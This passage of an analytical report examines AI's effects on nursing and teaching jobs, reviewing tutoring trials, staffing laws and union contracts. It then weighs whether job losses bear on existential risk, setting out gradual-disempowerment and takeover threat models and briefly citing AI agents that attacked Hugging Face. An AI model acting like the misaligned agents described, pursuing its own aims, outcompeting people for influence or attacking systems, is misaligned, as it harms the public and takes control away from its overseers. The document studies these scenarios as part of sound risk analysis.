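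*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional nurse, Susan, who can't find anyone with the authority to change a shift that an AI system gave her, and who later spends part of the night correcting AI summaries. Wells and Park based her on the experiences of real nurses, so her story shows what kinds of problems nurses complain about but not how common they are. Joe-Ann Fergus of the Massachusetts Nurses Association told Truthdig that the earlier new clinicians start using AI, the more likely they are to lose skills. A nurse who never learned to spot a deteriorating patient would be less able to overrule a bad prediction, and would give a system like CONCERN worse information.

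Supporters of AI nurses argue that patients need care that nobody is available to give. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, and Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal Medicare and Medicaid programmes, have both promoted AI nurses for places without enough doctors and nurses. At his confirmation hearing, Kennedy praised an AI nurse at the Cleveland Clinic that he said people could not distinguish from a human. The clinic replied that it had not developed one, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Ensuring that AI tools aren't called 'nurse'*. The mistake doesn't refute the argument about shortages. A telephone agent could be better than nothing in a town with no nurse, but in a city hospital that would like to pay for fewer nurses, the agent has to be compared with a nurse, and nobody has shown that it is as good.

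### Laws and contracts

Oregon's House Bill 2748 bars any nonhuman entity from using nursing titles. It passed the state's House by 53 votes to 4, according to the Oregon Legislature, and Bill Sponsor's *Oregon House Bill 2748* (2025) records that the governor signed it on 24 June 2025. California went somewhat further later that year, with a law against AI products that imply their advice comes from a licensed health professional. These laws protect patients from being misled, but they do not reserve any work for nurses. A hospital in Oregon can still use software to phone its patients, as long as the software isn't presented as a nurse.

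Union contracts can cover the work itself. *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) reports that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won protections on AI in a new contract that year. But such terms may be hard to enforce. Shuler says her union had already bargained for contract language to keep AI from replacing its members, and Montefiore laid off the twelve nurses anyway. A hospital can deny that it has replaced anyone with AI by saying its software only handles paperwork.

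Minimum staffing laws avoid that argument because they apply whatever a hospital's reason for having fewer nurses. California requires at least one licensed nurse for every five patients on medical and surgical wards, so a hospital there can't use the 22 minutes saved to assign a nurse a sixth patient. The rule would not have helped the nurses at Montefiore, who did not work on a ward. A hospital that can't recruit enough nurses may also have to close beds to comply, even if better software would one day let each nurse safely look after one more patient.

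## Teaching

In February 2025, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said on Jimmy Fallon's American talk show that AI would make great tutoring "free, commonplace" within ten years. When Fallon asked whether the world would still need humans, Gates answered, "Not for most things." News reports took his remarks as a forecast that AI would replace many teachers, though tutoring is only part of what teachers do. Most trials of AI in education test tutoring.

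### The parts of the job

| Part of the job | What software can do | Do tutoring trials test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Give explanations and examples at any hour | Yes |
| Practice and feedback | Set problems and respond to mistakes | Yes |
| Planning and marking | Draft lessons, worksheets and comments | No, but some other trials do |
| Motivating | Award points, praise and remind | Only partly, because an adult usually makes students attend |
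| Keeping order | Very little | No |
| Looking after children during the day | Almost nothing | No |

The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2020 that teachers in four countries worked about 50 hours a week and spent just under half of that time directly with students. Software could take over much of the other work without noticeably changing the classroom. The time with students is harder to divide into separate tasks, because a teacher explaining fractions is also supervising thirty children.

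Most trials report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Human tutoring programmes produce gains of about 0.3 SD on average, according to the research summary in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026).

### AI without a teacher in the room

The most quoted result comes from a physics course at Harvard, where Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues studied 194 students in autumn 2023. Each student had one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor and no teacher, and half had the AI lesson first. The class was a good comparison because students solved problems together while an instructor gave feedback. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) gives average scores of 4.4 after the AI lesson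 and 3.6 after the class, and reports that students learned about twice as much from the AI. Together, these figures imply an average score of about 2.8 before either lesson.

This was a large effect, but it came from two lessons, with a test straight afterwards. The instructors had also done much of the tutor's work in advance. KQED reports that Kestin gave it the feedback notes he planned to use in class. Harvard students who chose a physics course also need less persuading to do the work than most thirteen-year-olds. Kestin told the Harvard Gazette that AI tutors should help students prepare for in-person teaching, not replace it.

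*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for people preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, meaning that any difference was probably smaller than 0.25 SD. That margin is fairly wide, nearly as large as the average effect of a human tutoring programme. Still, the AI tutors had only simple instructions and no expert's notes, so the result is more impressive in that respect than Harvard's.

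Students usually have an ordinary chatbot and nobody to tell them how to use it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Half of the groups could use AI, and the others had the usual websites and readings. Supervisors watched all the groups, but nobody taught them. Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on a test taken without it, and 0.21 higher a week later. Those who had AI write for them handed in better essays on the day, but the essays they wrote without it a week later were no better than the comparison group's. They made up only 9 per cent of the AI users, perhaps seven people, so the trial can't show much about them.

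Schoolchildren in Turkey did worse. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly divided nearly a thousand high school students into three groups for maths revision sessions in class with their teachers. All three groups had their notes and textbook. One also had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and another had a version that gave hints teachers had helped design.

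| Group | Practice problems, compared with notes and textbook alone | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

The second row may matter more than the first. Students with the better chatbot more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than students with a textbook. A company could advertise those practice scores truthfully, even though they have little value.

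The undergraduates may have done better partly because they earned more money for higher test scores, which gave them a reason to learn rather than just finish. Outside experiments, many students probably behave more like the Turkish group. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of answers on a commercial maths platform and found that, after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the problems and learned less from them. The study is observational, so other changes in students' habits could explain part of the result. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes two AI tutors, one of which may have helped struggling middle schoolers while the other lowered college students' grades.

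### AI behind a human tutor

Tutor CoPilot suggests replies to human tutors, much like the customer service assistant that helped novices most. In a two-month trial, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (*Tutor CoPilot*, 2024) randomly gave it to about half of 783 online maths tutors, who taught 1,013 American children aged roughly eight to twelve. The other tutors worked as usual, so every child had a human tutor.

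The share of sessions in which the child passed a short quiz on the topic rose from 62 to 66 per cent. For the lowest-rated tutors it rose from 56 to 65 per cent, about the level the best-rated tutors reached without the tool. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year. The researchers found no significant gain on the end-of-year maths test, but children switched between tutors with and without the tool, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting one.

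A British trial went further and had AI draft the messages, which human tutors could edit before sending. It involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 on the maths platform Eedi. Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026) reports that students who received these messages later solved 66.2 per cent of problems on new topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for students whose tutors wrote their own. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the AI's drafts with few or no changes.

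This is a worse sign for tutors than Tutor CoPilot. If a tutor mostly approves drafts, one tutor can supervise several conversations, and the company needs fewer tutors unless many more families buy tutoring. Online tutoring by text has a lot in common with customer service. The Eedi students also still had their usual teachers at school.

### AI in a teacher's class

Four larger trials tested AI in courses run by teachers. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, examined an after-school programme in Nigeria. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, examined maths lessons in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education nonprofit Khan Academy, in Tennessee. In the fourth trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), lecturers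 designed AI tools for their own courses.

| Trial | Students | Length | Comparison group | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, English | 800, first year of senior secondary | 6 weeks | No after-school sessions | 0.31 SD |
| Sierra Leone, maths | 1,763, junior secondary | 8 weeks | Standard lessons for the same number of hours | 0.26 SD |
| Tennessee, remedial maths | 18 middle schools | 2 years | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
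| 19 universities | About 7,200, in 55 classes | University courses | Classes without the new AI tools | 0.32 SD |

The 0.31 SD gain in Nigeria combines the effects of the AI, six weeks of additional English and a teacher's attention, because the comparison group got no extra lessons. It is often treated as the effect of an AI tutor alone. The teachers, whom ICTworks describes as "orchestra conductors", opened each session with a prompt, helped students while they worked and led a discussion at the end. The test in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* also included questions about AI and digital skills, which the comparison group had less chance to learn. The gain in English alone was about 0.23 SD.

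The trial in Sierra Leone is a better test of AI, because both groups had the same hours of maths and their teachers had the same training. Pairs of students shared a device, and the teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. Google tested its own product, though an outside organisation wrote and ran the exams. The estimated effect is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Students who were already good at maths gained more. Google's team says the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's.

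The university trial also has a wide interval, from 0.06 to 0.59 SD, but most of its exams were supervised and on paper, so students could not use AI to answer them. The trial tests what lecturers can do with AI, and they had to design the tools before students could use them.

The Tennessee trial was the longest and had the smallest effect. A teacher or specialist led daily sessions for small groups of children who were behind in maths, and the children could open Khanmigo with one click. Nearly every child tried it. But the typical child sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and used it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most were one- or two-word answers, or clicks on a suggested prompt.

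Oreopoulos and Low think the gains probably came from doing more practice problems, since Khan Academy without an AI tutor seems to help about as much. Khan Academy emphasises a higher figure, an implied gain of 0.14 SD from a full year of active participation, and points out that many children in the comparison group were using other software. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the AI tutor caused the gains. The trial ended before Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo to start conversations itself, which might get more children to use it.

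Most of these children didn't ask for help, even though they had free software, time set aside to use it and an adult in the room. Part of a teacher's job is getting children to want to know the answer, and the AI tutor was worst at that.

The wider research is limited. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review from Stanford, found 52 studies that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that only 10 of them involved American schools, and that neither getting explanations from AI nor having it do the work led to consistently better results.

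### Saving teachers time

In 2024 the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds research in schools, published a trial of ChatGPT for lesson planning. In the trial, 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools prepared lessons for children aged 11 to 13. Half received a guide to using ChatGPT, and the others agreed not to use generative AI. Over ten weeks, the teachers with the guide spent 56 minutes a week planning these lessons, 31 per cent less than the 81 minutes the others spent. A panel of experienced teachers compared samples of the materials without knowing who had used AI, and found no difference in quality.

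Surveys suggest much larger savings. The polling company Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation asked 2,232 American teachers about the 2024–25 school year. About a third used AI every week, and they estimated it saved them 5.9 hours a week, compared with 25 minutes in the English trial. The trial covered only one kind of planning for two year groups, so the saving across a teacher's whole job could be well above 25 minutes. But the survey relied on teachers' guesses about how long the work would otherwise have taken, and the weekly users are probably the teachers who find AI most useful.

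AI can also help teachers give more and better feedback, but at least one study in the Stanford review found that teachers' use of AI lowered students' motivation and confidence. A student may work less hard on an essay if she thinks nobody will read it.

Even if the survey is right, saving teachers time doesn't reduce the number a school needs, because each class still has to have someone in front of it:

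teachers needed = (pupils ÷ class size) × weekly lessons per class ÷ weekly lessons per teacher

A hypothetical school gives each class 25 lessons a week.

| | Pupils | Class size | Lessons per teacher | Teachers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 600 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| AI shortens planning and marking | 600 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| Each teacher also takes two more lessons | 600 | 25 | 22 | About 27 |
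| Classes grow instead | 600 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Pupil numbers fall by 5%, without AI | 570 | 25 | 20 | 28.5 |

AI therefore reduces the number of teaching jobs only if schools use the time it saves to give teachers more lessons or larger classes. Teachers have the same reason as nurses to worry about who gets that time.

### Schools that teach mainly by software

Alpha School, a private chain that began in Austin, Texas, has its pupils study academic subjects on software for about two hours each morning. They spend the afternoon in workshops on skills such as public speaking and managing money. Most campuses charge $40,000 a year or more. Alpha calls its adults "guides" instead of teachers. They set goals with the children, encourage them, run the workshops and supervise the building, but they don't give lessons in maths or history. Alpha also motivates pupils with rewards they can spend.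 Much of the software is adaptive practice of the kind that existed before ChatGPT.

Alpha says its pupils learn at least twice as fast as others, based on a standardised test that many American schools use. Alpha did the analysis itself, and no independent study with a proper comparison group seems to exist. Parents who can pay $40,000 and choose an experimental school are unusual, and their children might do well in many schools. In January 2025 Pennsylvania refused to let people connected with Alpha open a publicly funded online school there, and called the AI teaching model untested. Arizona had approved a similar school a month earlier. The Arizona school's pupils have to take state tests, so it could eventually provide better evidence, though its families will also have chosen it.

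David Game College, a private college in London, started a "teacherless" course in September 2024 for GCSEs, the exams English students take at about 16. It had places for about 20 students, at roughly £27,000 a year, and employed three "learning coaches" to supervise and support them. That is about one adult for every seven students, a far higher proportion of staff than in an ordinary state school. Human teachers still taught subjects the college thought AI handled badly, such as art and sex education. Even excellent exam results from such a small group would not show how well the method would work elsewhere.

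Both schools use software for much of the explaining and practice, but neither has saved money on adult staff. If anything, their experience suggests that children who learn from software need more adult attention of other kinds. It also shows that the adults don't necessarily have to be qualified to teach a subject.

### When the classrooms closed

The pandemic kept hundreds of millions of children out of the classroom. In the Netherlands, primary schools closed for about eight weeks in 2020. Per Engzell, Arun Frey and Mark Verhagen compared test scores from before and after the closure and found that the average child had made little or no progress at home, even though the country has some of the best internet access in the world. Losses were up to 60 per cent larger for children whose parents had less education. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues later combined 42 studies from 15 countries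 and found an average loss of 0.14 standard deviations, about a third of a school year's learning.

When schools closed, many children lost a place to work and an adult who could see whether they were working, and video lessons did not make up for that. An AI tutor could have explained the material better than a worksheet, but without a teacher in the room it would have had the same difficulty as Khanmigo. The closures did not test AI tutors, which did not yet exist in their present form, or the removal of teachers, many of whom taught by video. Children were also frightened, isolated and sometimes bereaved.

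The closures also showed how much parents rely on schools for childcare. Benjamin Hansen, Joseph Sabia and Jessamyn Schaller found that when American schools reopened, more married women with school-age children went to work, and they worked longer hours. They found no similar change among comparable women without school-age children. Even if an AI tutor could teach a seven-year-old perfectly through a screen, someone would still have to be at home with the child.

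### Fewer pupils, less money and too few teachers

American public schools employed about 3.2 million teachers in autumn 2022, roughly as many as in 2019, although they had about 1.2 million fewer pupils. The National Center for Education Statistics projects that enrolment will fall further, from 49.6 million in 2022 to 46.9 million in 2031, mainly because people are having fewer children. If class sizes and teaching loads stayed the same, schools would need about 5 per cent fewer teachers:

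3.2 million × (1 − 46.9 ÷ 49.6) ≈ 174,000

Budgets are falling too. Congress gave schools about $190 billion in pandemic aid, and many districts used it to hire staff even as they lost pupils. Districts had to commit the last of the money by September 2024. A district could now be cutting teachers because it has fewer pupils and less money, without having bought any AI.

In 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the numbers of elementary, middle and high school teachers would each fall by about 2 per cent between 2024 and 2034. It also expected roughly 200,000 openings a year, nearly all to replace people who retire or leave. Falling enrolment alone might suggest a larger decline, so the projections show no sign of a large effect from AI. But the Bureau treats new technology cautiously, which probably makes its customer service forecast too mild, and the same caution applies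 here.

Many schools can't fill their teaching jobs. The Learning Policy Institute estimated in 2025 that about 411,500 teaching posts in the United States, or one in eight, were either vacant (about 45,600) or held by someone not fully certified for the work. Shortages can persist while enrolment falls, because surplus primary teachers in a city don't fill a physics post in a distant village. UNESCO estimates that countries worldwide will need to recruit 44 million primary and secondary teachers by 2030, including replacements for those who leave.

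AI is most likely to do a teacher's work in these places, because the alternative may be no physics lessons at all. The gain was much larger in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, than in Tennessee, though the trials differed in many other ways. But the school in Sierra Leone still needed a teacher to run the lesson and a device for every two students.

### How Gates's forecast is doing

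Gates's ten years run until 2035, so it is too early to say he was wrong. He is already nearly right about price. Khanmigo costs a school about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. *StudentBench* supports him on quality for motivated adults preparing for a test with clear answers. But if great tutoring has to be something most children use and learn from, the Tennessee trial suggests it is still some way off. Better design might close much of that gap by 2035, since the trial found more evidence of children ignoring the tutor than of the tutor explaining badly.

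The claim that people won't be needed has much less support. A school with a perfect tutor for every child would still need adults to keep order, notice when a child is unhappy or in danger, and look after younger children until their parents finish work, so a forecast about tutoring doesn't establish the claim. Nearly all the trials with schoolchildren kept a teacher or tutor involved, so they don't establish it either.

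Teachers could still lose from AI even if schools employ as many adults as they do now. If software did the explaining, a school might replace a qualified maths teacher with a supervisor who knows little maths and is paid less, as Alpha's model would allow. Rules on teachers' qualifications make this harder in state schools, but governments can relax those rules, and already let many uncertified people teach when schools are short of staff. Counting the adults in schools would not show this change, so a fair test of Gates's forecast would also have to include their qualifications and pay.

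## How the two concerns are connected

Layoffs in call centres are far from enough to show that AGI must be close, and unemployment of about 4 per cent is far from enough to show that warnings about superintelligence are hype. Some people draw these conclusions because evidence about jobs is often treated as evidence about existential risk. A more careful argument for a connection is that replacing workers could itself lead to humanity's permanent disempowerment.

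### Does job loss show that AGI is near?

An observation supports a theory only if it would be less likely were the theory false. If AGI were five years away, customer service jobs would probably be disappearing by now. But they would probably be disappearing even if AGI were fifty years away, because companies can use websites, contractors abroad or software that handles routine questions. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within five years. She thinks the recent fall in customer service employment was 90 per cent likely if AGI is that close and 70 per cent likely if it isn't. Her estimate should then rise to about 24 per cent:

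(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.24

Very limited machines can eliminate an occupation. Automatic exchanges, which can only connect calls, replaced most telephone operators in the twentieth century.

Job losses would be better evidence of AGI if they spread quickly through unrelated occupations and the same AI system took over each kind of work with little adaptation. So far, customer service has shrunk while nursing has grown. That is roughly what one would expect from useful but limited software, although an ageing population also helps explain the growth in nursing.

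### Does a calm labour market show that the danger is remote?

Employers can take years to use what a technology makes possible. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, but according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Owners had to redesign their factories before electricity saved them much. Companies that adopt AI likewise have to connect it to their records and check its output.

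A dangerous AI system could exist before it affected any jobs. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no employer could have replaced workers with it.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred agree that businesses have been slow to adopt AI, but they doubt that dangerous systems will arrive long before mass automation. They argue that developing powerful models costs so much that investors want profits along the way, which forces companies to release products. If they are right, little disruption to jobs is a weak sign that dangerous systems are not close. But investors also fund companies that they expect to become profitable later, and sales to programmers could fund a great deal of research while most other people's jobs stayed the same.

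A calm job market is more reassuring about the risk that people lose control because AI has replaced them at work than about other routes to catastrophe. That process can't have gone far if nearly everyone still has a job.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it. Their argument starts from the reasons that governments and companies have for serving people. Governments need them to pay taxes, fight and staff offices, and companies need them to work and buy things. In outline, the argument runs:

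1. AI systems become able to do most cognitive work better and more cheaply than people.
2. Firms replace their workers, because rivals that do so can charge less. Workers have few other jobs to move to, since AI can do those too.
3. Wages become a small share of income, so businesses pay less attention to what ordinary people want. AI systems also make more of the economic decisions.
4. Governments get most of their revenue from AI profits instead of people's work, and so have less reason to represent citizens.
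5. AI gives governments more influence over what people read, watch and believe, which makes it harder for people to organise.
6. When people try to change course, they have little power to do so. A strike, for example, achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers.

Losses of income and political influence reinforce each other, because people with less money have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to demand money. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

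The process would be an existential catastrophe only if people could never reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a separate condition. People might remain numerous and prosperous, and even keep formal authority, after losing any real influence over where civilisation was going. The chance of permanent disempowerment is then:

P(people lose their influence) × P(they can never regain it, given that they have lost it)

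The probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI is the probability that AGI is built multiplied by the probability that it causes such a catastrophe if built. Someone who puts both at 30 per cent should put the risk of catastrophe at 9 per cent. Job statistics are mostly evidence about whether AGI will be built.

### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, is the nearest existing example of a government that doesn't need its people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes this comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a rich country whose government gives citizens free healthcare and employs many of them. But Saudi citizens can't vote their rulers out, so the country is a better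 example of disempowerment than of poverty.

Norway also has a lot of oil but has remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that people can keep their power if they secure it early. However, Norway still depends on its citizens' work and taxes, so it doesn't show what would happen in a country that didn't.

### Would people let it happen?

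*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines accounts of gradual disempowerment in which each harm makes the next one worse, and objects that they leave out the people who would resist. Real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and form movements. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, the expectation of powerful AI could cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before the AI exists.

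Some workers have already resisted. American nurses have won contract terms on AI, and an Australian bank gave 45 people their jobs back after their union challenged its figures. Jedlička is right that a smooth, unopposed slide is unlikely. But these workers had power partly because their employers needed them or feared bad publicity. If AI could do their work, a strike would hurt their employers much less. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, when many people don't yet see a reason for it. Conflict could also make things worse, for example if a frightened government used AI to suppress protests.

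### Grace's and Whittlestone's arguments

Grace (2026) argues in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* that the two outcomes are often one issue. She expects people to build AI that does everything better than humans, turn it into agents that act independently, and fail to make those agents want the right things. Such agents could get their way without killing anyone, by outdoing people at everything they use to influence the world, including earning wages, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. Unemployment would be the most visible part of people's loss of influence. Grace finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy.

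She accepts that if people lost only their jobs, it would be terrible but would "probably not herald extinction". She also accepts that job loss and extinction could each happen without the other. AI that cared about people in the right way could leave them unemployed but safe, and a sufficiently capable system could kill everyone while they still had jobs.

Her argument shows that AI that outdoes people at everything and has its own aims could cause both outcomes. It gives no reason to think such AI is behind the job losses so far, and job losses with a different cause are no reason to expect the other outcome. Political influence also depends on more than skill. Retired people earn no wages but have plenty of influence, because they vote and own property. They live in societies that still need workers, though, and might lose that influence in one that didn't.

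In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone suggests that the two concerns may not be so far apart. She starts from Senator Blumenthal's question to Altman, which many people mocked because it seemed to confuse extinction with unemployment. If AI replaced almost all human work, people might have very little control over the resources they need to survive. Drawing on Kulveit and colleagues, she describes an economy so devoted to AI's needs that it no longer maintains the infrastructure and supply chains people depend on.

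Whittlestone assumes that AI becomes better than people at most cognitive tasks, that businesses automate a large majority of valuable work, and that people lose even high-level control of the AI systems in the economy. She calls these assumptions debatable but reasonable. In Grace's account, people lose control because AI agents have the wrong goals. Whittlestone does not say that the AI systems have goals of their own, so she needs another explanation of why people could not order them to keep the farms running.

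### Could people keep their income and their power?

A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, or citizens could own shares in the companies. If AI made goods much cheaper, even a modest share of its profits might support people comfortably. But people who depend on such payments need a way to stop the government from cutting them off, and the argument is that they would have lost that power.

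*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that governments and companies might stop serving ordinary people, but questions how the leaders of states and top AI companies would lose power unless the AI was misaligned. On this view, gradual disempowerment could leave a few people ruling everyone else. That could still be an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever, but it would be different from one in which all humans lose power, and the remedy would be to limit the power of those few people.

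A defender can reply that competition would weaken the leaders too. A chief executive who insisted on understanding every decision would lose business to one who let AI decide. Each leader might want to stop delegating but fear being the only one to stop, much as AI developers do now. Leaders could plausibly lose control of a company this way, but it is less convincing that every human would lose control forever. If the systems are obedient, leaders who see the danger can agree on rules and order their AI to follow them. The defender has to show that leaders would notice the danger too late or never agree.

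Mass unemployment is unlikely to lead to human extinction without misaligned AI. Even if one person owned every AI system and cared about nobody else, that person and their family would still have plenty to eat. For everyone to die, the AI systems would have to disregard even their owners, or someone would have to use them to kill everyone, and mass unemployment doesn't explain why either would happen.

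### Could people keep their jobs?

Some economists expect people to still have work even if AI is better at everything. Their reason is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at every task. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary should still spend her time on law. Likewise, if computing time is scarce, it makes sense to save it for the most valuable tasks and leave the rest to people.

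This principle guarantees neither enough jobs nor a decent wage. If AI does a task n times as fast as a person, an employer has no reason to pay the person more than:

highest hourly wage = price of an hour of AI ÷ n

Suppose AI is a hundred times as fast as people at legal research and ten times as fast at answering letters. People would answer the letters, because AI's advantage is smaller there. They could earn up to $30 an hour if an hour of AI costs $300, but only up to 50 cents if the price falls to $5. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the point with horses, which people still keep for pleasure, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

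In his Epoch AI article *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) accepts that wages rose through two centuries of automation but warns that AGI could break the pattern. He sets a high bar for AGI, which must be able to substitute for workers in every task. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* points out that new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines took over old ones. This is a good reply to the claim that machines have been steadily putting people out of work, but it is weaker against AGI in Barnett's sense, which could do the new tasks as well.

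*AGI will not make labor worthless* takes a more hopeful view, in which people find profitable ways to work alongside automated production and spend the new wealth on human pursuits. The outcome depends heavily on how cheap and plentiful AGI becomes. People might also pay extra for a nurse or musician because that person is human, and the formula above does not cover such work.

### How much displacement would it take?

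The arguments for gradual disempowerment assume that AI does almost all human work, which is far more displacement than any country has seen. If AI took every customer service, registered nursing and public school teaching job in the United States, about 94 per cent of the country's jobs would remain.

In the first eleven months of 2026, US employers blamed AI for cutting roughly one in every thousand jobs. If no new jobs replaced those lost, AI would take about five hundred years to eliminate half of all jobs at that pace, but only about nine years if the losses doubled every year. The doubling is hypothetical, but it shows why low losses today are only limited reassurance.

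Nobody knows where the threshold is. A government might neglect its citizens well before they were all unemployed, especially if it already had little reason to listen to them. Taxes give a rough idea of how far away the threshold is. In 2024, individual income tax and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and much of that came from people's pay. Whittlestone mentions another measure that Kulveit and colleagues propose, AI's share of economic output. A sharp change in either measure would be better evidence of gradual disempowerment than layoffs in one occupation.

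### Do warnings about extinction distract from jobs?

Some critics think the two concerns compete for attention. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their reasoning as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn the discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
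2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first step. Executives are prominent in policy debates about many industries, even when extinction is not at issue. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. In 2024, Google suspended an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what the critics would predict. President Biden's executive order on AI covered job displacement, fraud and bias, although his successor revoked it in January 2025.

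They also reject the assumption that attention to one harm must take attention away from another. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill supports this point, since it lists both loss of control and damage to labour markets. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning biased data might do nothing to reduce existential risk. Even if the distraction were severe, it would be a reason to talk about extinction less, but not to think it unlikely.

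*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes a stronger version of the complaint. It calls job displacement an observable risk and the misalignment of superintelligence a speculative one, and argues that governments should concentrate on the first. But its evidence on displacement is a figure of more than 300 million jobs "at risk", not a count of jobs lost. El Louadi also wrote before the attack on Hugging Face, so his claim that AI shows no autonomous agency is out of date. The distinction reflects a real difference in evidence, since no superintelligence exists to observe. But it is a poor guide to priorities by itself, because it leaves out how bad each outcome would be and whether people could reverse it.

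### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news items about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read none. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the same newspaper style, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

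Reading about existential risk made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In all groups, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result does give the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, the difference was just short of statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the ratings were slightly higher among people who read about existential risk, but the difference was not significant.

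The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about politics, because a reader can worry about two things at once, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. They also measured opinions soon after reading, so they can't show what years of coverage would do. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes herself made the modest claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

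Campaigners have a different reason to prefer talking about jobs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms such as disruption to their work. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, which gives them practical experience of the subject but also a professional interest in the findings.

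### Which policies help with which concern?

Few policies help equally with job loss and existential risk. The table separates sudden takeover from gradual disempowerment because the same policy can affect them differently.

| Policy | Near-term job loss | Sudden AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and unemployment pay | Helps | No effect | Little effect |
| Universal basic income | Replaces lost income | No effect | Gives people money, but not power |
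| Alignment research and outside safety tests | No effect | Helps, if they work | Probably not enough |
| Tax on the use of AI | Slows replacement and raises money | Little effect | Could help or harm |
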